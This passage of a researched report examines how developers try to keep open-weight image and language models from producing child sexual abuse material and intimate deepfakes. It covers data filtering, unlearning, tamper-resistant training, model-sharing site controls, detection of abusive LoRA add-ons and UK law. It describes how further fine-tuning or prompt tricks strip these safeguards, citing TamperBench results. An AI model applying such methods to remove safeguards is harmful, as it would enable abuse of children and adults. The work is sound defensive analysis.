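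Publishing weights also has benefits, including private use on one's own computer, independent research and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. A developer has to weigh these against the risks before release, because it can't reverse the decision. If it later discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but people who already have the old version can keep using and sharing it.

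## Keeping a capability out of open weights

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model gives the user whatever abilities those refusals were blocking. For protection to last after release, the developer has to keep the ability out of the model or make it hard to restore. The developer can filter the training data so the model never learns the ability, suppress it in the finished model (known as unlearning), or train the model to resist later changes. Researchers judge all three methods by their tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore the blocked ability.

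Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard of this kind. A developer can only hope to make removing the safeguard too slow, expensive or difficult for most people.

### How long a model holds out

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues propose a way to measure this difficulty in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a code is secure if breaking it would take an impractically long time. An image model is secure against a given attacker if:

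t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time the attacker needs to adapt the model, which is zero if they use it unchanged. The time to generate and check one picture is t₂, and Q is the number of pictures they must generate for a good chance of getting what they want. The developer chooses t_max, the time the model should withstand an attack, for which Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example.

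If every attempt has the same independent chance r of success, Q is the smallest whole number n for which:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

The left side is the chance of at least one success in n attempts, and α is the chance the attacker wants. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − α) ÷ ln(1 − r). With α set at 0.95:

- If r = 0.2, then ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4, so Q = 14.
- If r = 0.001, then ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so Q = 2,995.

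If each attempt takes ten seconds, 14 attempts take a little over two minutes and 2,995 take about eight hours. A model that produces the forbidden picture only once in a thousand attempts would therefore fall far short of lasting 20 years. To last that long without any adaptation, it would have to produce the picture no more than about once in 21 million attempts.

With open weights, no company can stop the attempts by closing an account, and the attacker can also adapt the model. A huge Q gives little protection if a short round of further training raises r to 0.2. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open models should aim to bring t₁ close to t_max, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training a new one.

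The measure is more useful for finding weak safeguards than for confirming that a safeguard is strong, because one quick successful attack proves that a model is insecure, but no one can try every prompt and every form of adaptation. Choosing t_max is also hard, since some offenders may be willing to wait days for a result and share the cost of computing.

### Children wearing glasses

Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough, because a model may combine what it learns from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography. A developer could instead remove every picture of a person. Researchers have trained a model this way and could not get it to produce people at all, but few customers would want it. Removing only pictures of children or only sexual content does less damage to the model's usefulness. Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing pictures of children,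 since "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

Child safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had previously tested whether this kind of filtering works.

The researchers could not test the filter on CSAM for legal and ethical reasons, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable someone is and how old they look. The filter removed pictures of children but left many of adults in glasses, so a model trained on the filtered data would have to combine the concepts of "child" and "glasses" to generate a child wearing glasses.

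Creţu and colleagues' best detector finds 94 per cent of pictures with children in them. In a dataset of two billion pictures, it would still miss about 8.5 million if 7 per cent showed children. They trained image models from scratch on two much smaller datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people whether the resulting pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

| | Smaller dataset (2.3 million pictures) | Larger dataset (34.3 million pictures) |
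|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children left after filtering | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed if software improves the prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after further training, compared with an unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |

The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. A result of 12 means that each attempt had about a 22 to 24 per cent chance of succeeding. Filtering clearly had some effect, since people were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed the target, but 12 attempts take only a few minutes.

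Further training on pictures of children removed almost all of the remaining protection in 16 minutes on one graphics card. Filtering also made no measurable difference when Creţu and colleagues adapted the models to depict a particular child. They used young actors who had become famous only after the datasets were collected, so the models had not already learned their faces. The result suggests that filtering out children would do little to protect the classmate in the yearbook photograph once someone had adapted an open model to her face.

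Filtering had a longer-lasting effect on how old the children in the pictures looked. People judged those in the filtered models' pictures to be seven or eight years older, on average, than those in the unfiltered models' pictures. Further training reduced the gap to about three years. The number of attempts needed depends on what counts as success, so a stricter definition that required a young child would have made the filtered models look more secure.

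#### A perfect filter

Better detectors might leave too few unwanted pictures in the training data for a model to learn from. Creţu and colleagues tested whether further training could undo even perfect filtering. They needed a concept that was certain to be absent from the model's original data, so they chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4.

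None of the prompts or descriptions tried made the model draw the character Sprigatito. After further training on a small set of pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. At that rate, Q is 2. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have given the model a hint, but a repeat of the test with the letters scrambled still succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

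A cartoon character with one fixed appearance is probably easier to learn than a broad, varied category. Still, the experiment shows that leaving a concept out of the training data entirely doesn't by itself make a model hard to adapt. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

#### Side effects and limits

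Filtering also changed pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in its data included children. Filtered models also drew mothers as older. A more selective filter corrected some of these changes but introduced others.

The experiment's limits could bias the results in either direction. A child wearing glasses is a much simpler subject than CSAM, which might take more attempts to generate. But the models tested were small by commercial standards, and larger ones are generally better at combining ideas. The test also removed only one of the two ingredients, and it provides no direct evidence about a model trained without sexual content, which a developer would need to filter out to prevent intimate images of adults.

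### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ran something close to that second experiment in public. It trained the first versions of its image model, released between August and October 2022, on web pictures that included pornography. For version 2, released that November, it filtered adult content out of the training data. In its July 2023 technical report on SDXL, a later model, the company did not say whether the training data contained such material.

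*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the altered versions of each model on Civitai, a large model-sharing site. The last row of the table is calculated from its figures.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content in the training data | Included | Filtered | Not disclosed |
| Altered models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
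| Non-sexual models (approximate) | 75,700 | 930 | 27,600 |

Sexual pictures followed the same pattern. Searches on the site returned more than 179,000 results for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use. They infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content after users complained about version 2.

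The difference between 37,075 and 186 is about 200-fold, but the last row suggests that much of it arose because people made few altered models of any kind from version 2. If they had made sexual ones in the same proportion as for version 1, there would have been about 460. The actual figure is about 60 per cent lower, which is still a substantial reduction.

That adjustment may overcorrect, because the filter itself could have made version 2 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote one user who said that people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual content. If many others left for the same reason, the filter also accounts for some of the missing non-sexual models. The true effect therefore probably lies between the lower estimate from the proportions and the higher one from the raw counts.

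Version 2 also had a new component for interpreting prompts, and users complained that the model was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design or users' preferences may have contributed. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, during which people began building tools for it and altered versions of it.

The comparison measures the popularity of sexual content in general, most of which need not involve abuse. It also doesn't show that version 2 couldn't produce such content. Creţu and colleagues cite later research in which version 2 still generated sexually explicit pictures.

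The two studies can be reconciled because Creţu and colleagues measured what someone can do with a filtered model, while the Civitai figures reflect what people chose to do when an unfiltered one was also available. A skilled user could have trained the missing capability into version 2, but had little reason to while version 1 remained online. Filtering one model may therefore have moved people to another without preventing much abuse.

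Filtering sexual content out of training data doesn't always deter people from using a model to make it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a popular open video model whose developer said it had scored all the training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. People still widely use the model to make sexual videos. The developer described its filtering in a single sentence and did not answer questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or other people restored the capability through further training.

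### Text models that never learned

The best results for filtering come from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter had two stages. A quick keyword search passed about 92 per cent of the documents without further checks, and a classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged.

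O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could get 46 per cent of these right just by choosing the longest answer, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, the model had to assess each answer separately and couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but scored about the same as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

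O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates). The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. They resisted retraining for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid those other methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

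When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as any other model would. Adding an unlearning method helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with a supplied passage. Image editors have a similar weakness, because someone who uploads a photograph supplies the face, so the model doesn't need to have learned it.

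Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of documents to include errors, then mixed these into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

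The result has not held for every model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, and that another study had little success with narrower scientific topics. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fairly small models with modest abilities, and they expect that stronger attacks than theirs exist.

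### Rare facts and common parts

Filtering works for weapons biology but barely works for pictures of children wearing glasses. This may be because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. If the relevant papers are missing, a model can't easily work out the details of a laboratory procedure from unrelated documents.

Some capabilities depend on particular facts, but general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of such behaviour to avoid it.

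Abuse images are more like the second group. A model can assemble them from bodies, faces, poses and skin, which appear in an enormous number of innocent pictures, so there may be no small set of images whose removal would prevent this. The developer has to remove an entire common category, and the detector's errors then leave millions of examples behind.

Some research suggests that image models need a minimum number of examples before they can combine a concept with others. If so, an imperfect filter might be good enough. But if the minimum were 1,000 pictures and the original dataset contained 140 million pictures of children, the filter could miss no more than one in 140,000. The best detector that Creţu and colleagues tested misses about one in 16. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list the effect of partly cleaning a dataset as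 an open problem, partly because researchers can't lawfully generate CSAM to find out what a model can do.

The two cases also differ in how easily an attacker can replace what the developer removed. Computing is cheap in both, as Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For weapons biology, the harder part may be finding suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless biology dataset they used belonged to a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous dataset would require scarcer expertise. t₁ doesn't include the time spent gathering such data, so it probably understates the protection. This omission makes little difference for images, because ordinary photographs of people are free and plentiful.

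For a general-purpose image model, filtering out adult content therefore looks more promising than filtering out images of children. It addresses intimate images of adults as well as CSAM, and the model can still draw families and playgrounds. However, an attacker can easily find adult content to replace what was removed, and the filtering impairs some legitimate uses, such as medical illustration and life drawing.

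Another approach would leave both ingredients in the data but prevent the model from combining them. Kale and colleagues call this preventing "concept fusion". One idea is to keep sensitive material in a separate store that the model consults only when permitted. But someone would first have to sort the material reliably, and the model might become worse at generating harmless pictures. Most research on how models represent individual concepts has been on text and classifiers, so developers of image generators have little to build on.

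### Removing an ability after training

Filtering can't help a developer who discovers a problem after training. Kale and colleagues call retraining without the offending data the gold standard, but it is usually far too expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that changes the finished model.

One well-known method, circuit breaking, works on a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a request. Let h be the original activity for a given example and h′ the activity after unlearning. For harmless examples, training keeps h′ close to h. For harmful ones, it pushes the two lists towards being unrelated:

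(h · h′) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) ≈ 0

The early Stable Diffusion filter used the same similarity measure to compare pictures with forbidden concepts. When the similarity is near 0, the model should no longer be able to interpret the harmful request.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Even successful removal may not be enough if the model learns well from its prompt, because a user can supply the missing knowledge there.

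#### Training against an attacker

Developers can also prepare a model for tampering. During training, a program repeatedly imitates an attacker who trains the model on harmful examples. It then adjusts the original parameters so that the next attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise:

error on ordinary tasks(θ) + λ × harmful ability after a simulated attack(θ)

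The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for protection. A large λ may produce a model that resists tampering but is worse at other tasks. The method also prepares the model only for the kinds of attack that the program imitates, and a real attacker can use a different kind.

Researchers who develop these defences often report that the defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack them, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, five of them with added defences, and got every model to comply with harmful requests while largely preserving its abilities.

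The gap between developers' own tests and outside ones is a reason to be cautious about new results for image models. Kamachee and colleagues cite one unlearning method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content and still let the model learn from harmless pictures. That would clearly improve on the several hundred steps typical of outside tests, although steps aren't directly comparable across models and types of data. Most other unlearning methods for image models fail against carefully chosen prompts or a small amount of further training.

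CSAM presents an additional difficulty because developers usually need examples of what an attacker would use to train a model against the attack, and they can't lawfully hold CSAM. Kale and colleagues suggest working with harmless substitutes and building models that break down when someone tries to train them for "nudifying". They also point out that existing methods offer at best a probability that a concept has been removed. For CSAM, they want a guarantee that the illegal images no longer influence the model's output at all, which approximate unlearning can't give.

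### The FLUX.2 tests

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company applied several of these measures to five open-weight image models in its FLUX.2 family. The company filtered pornography from the training data and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM. It then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress their ability to make abusive images from either a written prompt or an uploaded photograph.

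Black Forest Labs hired a testing company, Cinder, to attack the models at several stages of development. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, and people judged whether each result might be CSAM or NCII. The final models had 77 to 98 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than earlier versions, and less than a tenth as many as other popular open models, including some from much larger companies. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which people are most likely to run on their own computers, did best.

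Creţu's measure shows roughly what such a reduction could mean for someone who uses the model unchanged. Suppose an early version produced a forbidden picture in 20 per cent of attempts, giving a Q of 14. The table shows the effect of the smallest and largest reductions.

| | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Early version (assumed) | 20% | 14 |
| 77% reduction | 4.6% | 64 |
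| 98% reduction | 0.4% | 748 |

Several hundred attempts would deter many casual users, especially if each took a minute on an ordinary laptop. The starting rate of 20 per cent is an assumption. The company's chart shows each model's failure rate relative to the worst one tested, so the actual rates are unclear. A developer could halve or quarter a very high rate and still have an unsafe model.

It is also unclear which measure had the largest effect. Black Forest Labs attributes the 77 to 98 per cent reduction to the fine-tuning that followed the main training, but the comparison with rival models reflects everything the company did, including its data filtering. The distinction matters for durability, because suppression added by fine-tuning is the kind that further fine-tuning has most often undone.

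Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure whether the safeguards would survive such tampering, but it expects attackers to need more expertise, data and computing than with other models. That is plausible for FLUX.2, because an attacker would have to overcome both the filtering and the later training, but the Sprigatito experiment is a reason not to assume the extra effort would be large. Black Forest Labs also says ordinary moderation can catch nearly all the remaining failures. Its licence requires filters, but the company cannot make sure they run outside its own service.

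A developer can do some of this testing before the weights become public. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, for instance by first letting people use or fine-tune it through a hosted service. If users find a way to make abusive images, the developer can retrain the model before copies spread. This won't reveal much about tampering unless the service lets testers fine-tune the model on harmful or substitute data, which a company would normally block.

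Few developers publish results of this kind. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models. The developers of only two reported filtering sexual content from the training data, one of them in an email. No developer reported testing how the model behaved after harmful fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open models a key gap in the evidence.

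OpenAI tested gpt-oss in this way before release, deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, and reported that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues describe the data filtering as ineffective, so the model may have stayed below the threshold because it wasn't capable enough. They know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

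## Controls on the sites that share models and apps

A developer's tests before release cover only its own version of a model. Kamachee and colleagues find that altered versions, which other people make and share afterwards, contribute heavily to the misuse of open-weight models. People find these versions on model-sharing sites, and ready-made "nudify" apps through app stores, search engines and advertisements. The companies that run these services can make the tools harder to find, download or pay for.

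The standard way to alter an image model is with a small add-on file called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model consists largely of grids of numbers. Retraining a grid W that measures 1,000 by 1,000 would change a million numbers. A LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, ΔW, which is the product of two narrow grids:

ΔW = B × A

If B measures 1,000 by 16 and A measures 16 by 1,000, the file stores 32,000 numbers for that grid, about 3 per cent of the million in the full grid. The whole add-on may take a few megabytes. It can teach a model a drawing style, a type of building or the face of a particular woman. Civitai says its users trained 446,000 add-ons on the site in 2024.

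### What each company can refuse

| Service | What it can remove or refuse | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site, such as Civitai or Hugging Face | Models, add-ons, sample pictures and uploaders' accounts | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Code-hosting site, such as GitHub | Deepfake software and its instructions | Copies on other sites |
| App store | An app's listing and updates | Websites that offer the same service |
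| Search engine | Links to tools and to the sites that promote them | Links that people pass on in forums and chats |
| Advertising network | Advertisements for nudify services | Word of mouth |
| Payment firm | Card payments to an app or site | Free tools and other ways to pay |

Some of these services also direct users to other services. Ding and colleagues describe a popular face-swapping program on GitHub whose page sent users to a deepfake pornography site for technical help. If GitHub removed such a page, it would remove the referral as well as the software.

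Removal often moves people elsewhere. In February 2018 Reddit closed its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them moved to a site recommended on a GitHub page, and that site stayed online until 2025.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that inconvenience still reduces abuse, and they compare such abuse with online piracy. They cite a finding that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 per cent when search engines removed links to pirated copies, although determined users could still find them. The comparison is imperfect because a film pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. But many people who make such fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up easily.

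A model-sharing site that also runs models for its users can apply the same controls as any other hosted service. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Civitai suppresses CSAM in its own web-based generator. However, Civitai still depends on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful models among its uploads.

### A few models behind most of the sexual content

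Kamachee and colleagues measured which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. They began with every general-purpose video model on Hugging Face from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They then grouped related versions into ten families.

They then looked for places where they could count results for each family, but most of the 50 or more sites, apps and chat groups they examined had no usable counts. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, along with Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. On Civitai and the archive, they searched with the filter for sexual content on and off, and took the difference between the totals as the number of sexual models.

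| Share of results | Reddit forums | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual results: leading family | 45.5% | 62.0% | 94.1% |
| Sexual results: second family | 40.1% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Sexual results: all the others | 14.4% | 22.2% | 1.0% |
| Non-sexual results: the family that leads for sexual ones | 24.0% | 41.2% | 90.6% |

Two families account for more than three-quarters of the sexual results in each count. The last row shows that much of this concentration reflects general popularity. The family that made 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai also made 91 per cent of the non-sexual ones. Popularity doesn't explain all of it, though, because that family's share of sexual models and Reddit results was disproportionately high.

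Kamachee and colleagues used sexual content as a stand-in for abuse because searching for non-consensual images would have raised legal and ethical problems. Most sexual videos may show invented adults, and the study can't show whether abusers prefer the same models as everyone else. The search results measure mentions and uploads, not how often people use a model. The study covers English-language platforms and leaves out videos made by adding motion tools to image generators, which the researchers consider a substantial fraction. They chose Civitai partly for its searchable counts, so the figures don't show what share of all such models it hosts.

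In May 2026 they also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms that people often associate with abuse, and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms are everyday words, so a site might want to check these models, but they are not all necessarily abusive.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The news site 404 Media reported that a card processor had stopped serving Civitai.

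The ban covered models of real people, whether or not the models were sexual. An add-on trained on ordinary photographs of an actress contains nothing explicit, but a user can combine it with a sexual model to make fake nudes of her. A moderator who had to prove a sexual purpose would miss the add-on. Under the broader rule, the moderator only has to recognise that it depicts a real person. The rule also removes models made for satire and models people have made of themselves.

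404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. But users organised to archive the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some depicted celebrities who were minors in the source pictures. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, yet some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

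The ban removed the models from the site where most people would have looked first, but nobody can say how much it reduced abuse without download figures from before and after. The re-upload shows that one site's ban achieves much less when another large site is slow to enforce its own rules.

Payment firms can act faster than legislators because a site that loses card payments loses income at once. They have less influence over a site that shares files for free, and they may also cut off lawful adult services to protect themselves.

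### Why matching works less well for models

If the 5,000 re-uploaded files were exact copies, Hugging Face could have blocked them with a list of cryptographic hashes from Civitai. A shared list would be inexpensive and would stop people from moving an unaltered banned file to another site.

Hash matching is much weaker once someone alters the file. Perceptual hashing has no easy equivalent for models, because two models can produce nearly the same pictures while most of their stored numbers differ. Someone who still has the training pictures can also train a replacement that isn't derived from the banned file.

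Missing a model also does more damage than missing one copy of a known photograph, because the model can produce any number of new pictures, none of which is on a hash list.

Reviewers can check a match by looking at the photograph, but they can't tell what a model does by looking at its file, which contains only numbers. The obvious way to find out is to generate pictures with it, which could be a crime if the model produces CSAM.

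Sites cannot rely on uploaders' descriptions of how a model was trained, because uploaders can leave this information out or make it up. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 image-model add-ons from a large hosting site. About 21 per cent came with a detailed record of their training, and another 45 per cent came with only a few basic facts.

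### Inspecting a model without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to examine an add-on without generating an image. The audit starts from random noise, as an image generator normally does, but looks only at what happens inside the model:

1. The program attaches the add-on to the original model and supplies random noise, with no written prompt.
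2. At each step, it records the activity in selected layers of the model.
3. It averages these records over all the steps, which gives a list of numbers, h, for that sample of noise. It never converts the result into a picture.
4. It repeats this with m samples of noise and averages the lists:

   fingerprint = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) ÷ m

5. A simple classifier, trained on add-ons with known labels, uses the fingerprint to judge whether the new one is harmless, adult or specialised for CSAM.

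The researchers call this Gaussian probing, after the type of random noise it uses. It can work because add-ons for similar content tend to change the model's internal activity in similar ways.

They tested it on real add-ons specialised for CSAM, which stayed with organisations legally authorised to hold them. The around 1,000 harmless and adult add-ons came from Civitai. The third row of the table is calculated from the number tested.

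| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM add-ons tested | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| Correctly identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest true detection rate compatible with this result | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Harmless add-ons wrongly classed as CSAM | under 1% | under 1% | 4.2% |

A perfect score on 18 add-ons doesn't establish a perfect method. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of catching all n add-ons is pⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives:

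p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 18, p is about 0.85. This figure assumes the add-ons are independent and typical of those in circulation. If several came from the same maker, the evidence is even weaker. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results show that the groups can be separated under these conditions, not that detection would be nearly perfect in use.

The audit also classed 2 to 4 per cent of the adult add-ons as CSAM. Some of these classifications may be correct, because people could have trained the add-ons partly on abuse images without saying so.

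False alarms would be a practical problem for a large site. Suppose Civitai had screened the 446,000 add-ons its users trained in 2024, and one in 1,000 was specialised for CSAM. A detector that missed none would find all 446. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 would be correct. At the 4.2 per cent false-alarm rate for FLUX.1, about one in 43 would be correct.

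Twelve false alarms a day is manageable, but a reviewer still can't lawfully test a flagged add-on by generating pictures. The site could instead examine the description, the sample gallery and the uploader's other files, and hold the add-on back in the meantime. A mistaken delay does little harm, but the site would need more than the classifier's score before reporting to the police, because a mistaken report could do serious harm.

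The researchers also checked whether a dishonest uploader could fool the audit. On Civitai, sexual add-ons tended to change a model more than harmless ones did, and a simpler classifier that worked directly on the stored numbers relied on this difference. When the researchers removed the difference, that classifier's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.92 to 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This test covered only one form of disguise, and the researchers have asked others to report weaknesses privately so that users of the method can fix them first.

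#### Reading the file alone

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, avoid running the model at all. They look for the main direction of change in an add-on's numbers. In the simplest case, ΔW is the product of a column w, which represents what the add-on puts into the picture, and a row a, which represents the cue that triggers it. If w is (3, 4) and a is (2, 1), then ΔW is:

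| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 4 |

Both columns are multiples of (3, 4). Doubling every number would give the file a different cryptographic hash, but both columns would still point in the direction of (3, 4). In a real add-on, the program finds the strongest direction in each chosen layer and passes these directions to a simple classifier.

This method distinguished add-ons trained on the faces of adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993. When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 add-ons for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it made no confident mistakes. It also recognised most add-ons whose makers had hidden a child's face behind a special trigger word.

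All these add-ons were harmless, and the faces were synthetic. The experiment shows that software can detect children's faces in an add-on, but not that it can detect abuse. The software might well flag an add-on for illustrating children's books. A usable system would also need to recognise sexual content, and someone with legal access to CSAM add-ons would have to test it.

Each type of base model needs its own classifier. Given the concentration that Kamachee and colleagues found, classifiers for a few popular families would cover much of what people upload. A classifier reads the file quickly and needs no graphics card, so police could also use one on add-ons that never passed through a sharing site, such as those on a seized computer.

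Neither method can show whether a person agreed to appear. An add-on trained on a classmate's school photographs would look like any other add-on for generating a face, so sites still need a way to receive complaints and a rule against unauthorised likenesses.

### Laws against abuse tools

British law already banned AI-generated CSAM, but not the models that offenders adapt to make it. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that offenders train models on abuse images or on a particular child's likeness and sell them at a significant profit. The IWF found one anonymous page with links to models of 128 named victims.

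The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The definition covers programs, data and services, so it includes small add-ons as well as complete models. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence if they did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. The Home Office says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse.

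Internet services that store users' files are exempt if they did not know that a file was an image generator and removed it promptly once they knew. This protects a site from prosecution over one bad upload among hundreds of thousands. It also gives the site little reason to inspect its files, since a site that never does so can stay exempt until someone complains. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run or moderate a service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, but it does not cover sites that are merely careless.

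Under the Act's section on *Purported intimate image generators*, it is also a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating such images, such as a nudify app. The government proposed this offence on 23 February, a few weeks after the Grok scandal (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026). The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* doesn't list possession among the banned acts, so the offence appears to target the suppliers of these apps and not the people who install them. Those people may still commit a crime by using the apps.

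Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). DWF's list of *seven key policing changes now in force* mentions "image generators" under intimate image abuse, which probably refers to nudify tools. In August, the official text still marked the offence on child sexual abuse image generators as not in force.

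In the United States, most state laws on intimate deepfakes apply to the person who makes or shares the picture. But Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology if someone has used it to make deepfakes and the company had no reasonable safeguards. The law could apply to general-purpose models, which the British offences mostly don't cover, though a court would have to decide what counts as reasonable when users can remove the safeguards.

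The EU's new ban on AI systems for making CSAM and intimate deepfakes could also cover a general-purpose model. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a hobbyist who gives away an add-on, which works only with a separate model.

### Permission to test

Laws against CSAM can also prevent developers from testing whether their models produce it. MIT IMES's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* notes that generating such material is illegal in the United States whatever the intention. Tech Policy Press's *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that companies and researchers who want to run such tests have no federal protection.

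Developers can test separately whether a model can generate a child and whether it can generate a naked adult. Thorn suggests treating a model that can do both as capable of making CSAM. This rule is cautious and requires no illegal images, but the tests can't measure how readily a model combines the two kinds of content or whether a safeguard has made that harder.

Britain's new Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess CSA image generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. AISI expects a small number of AI developers and charities to receive permission, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. It is working with the Home Office on conditions to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

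Licensed testing could show whether a base model is safe enough to release. It could also provide the missing evidence about methods such as the one Africa and colleagues tested on harmless faces. It would help less with altered models, because nobody can test in advance every version users will make. AISI says checks on base models can't fully prevent misuse.

### The protocol for developers and hosts

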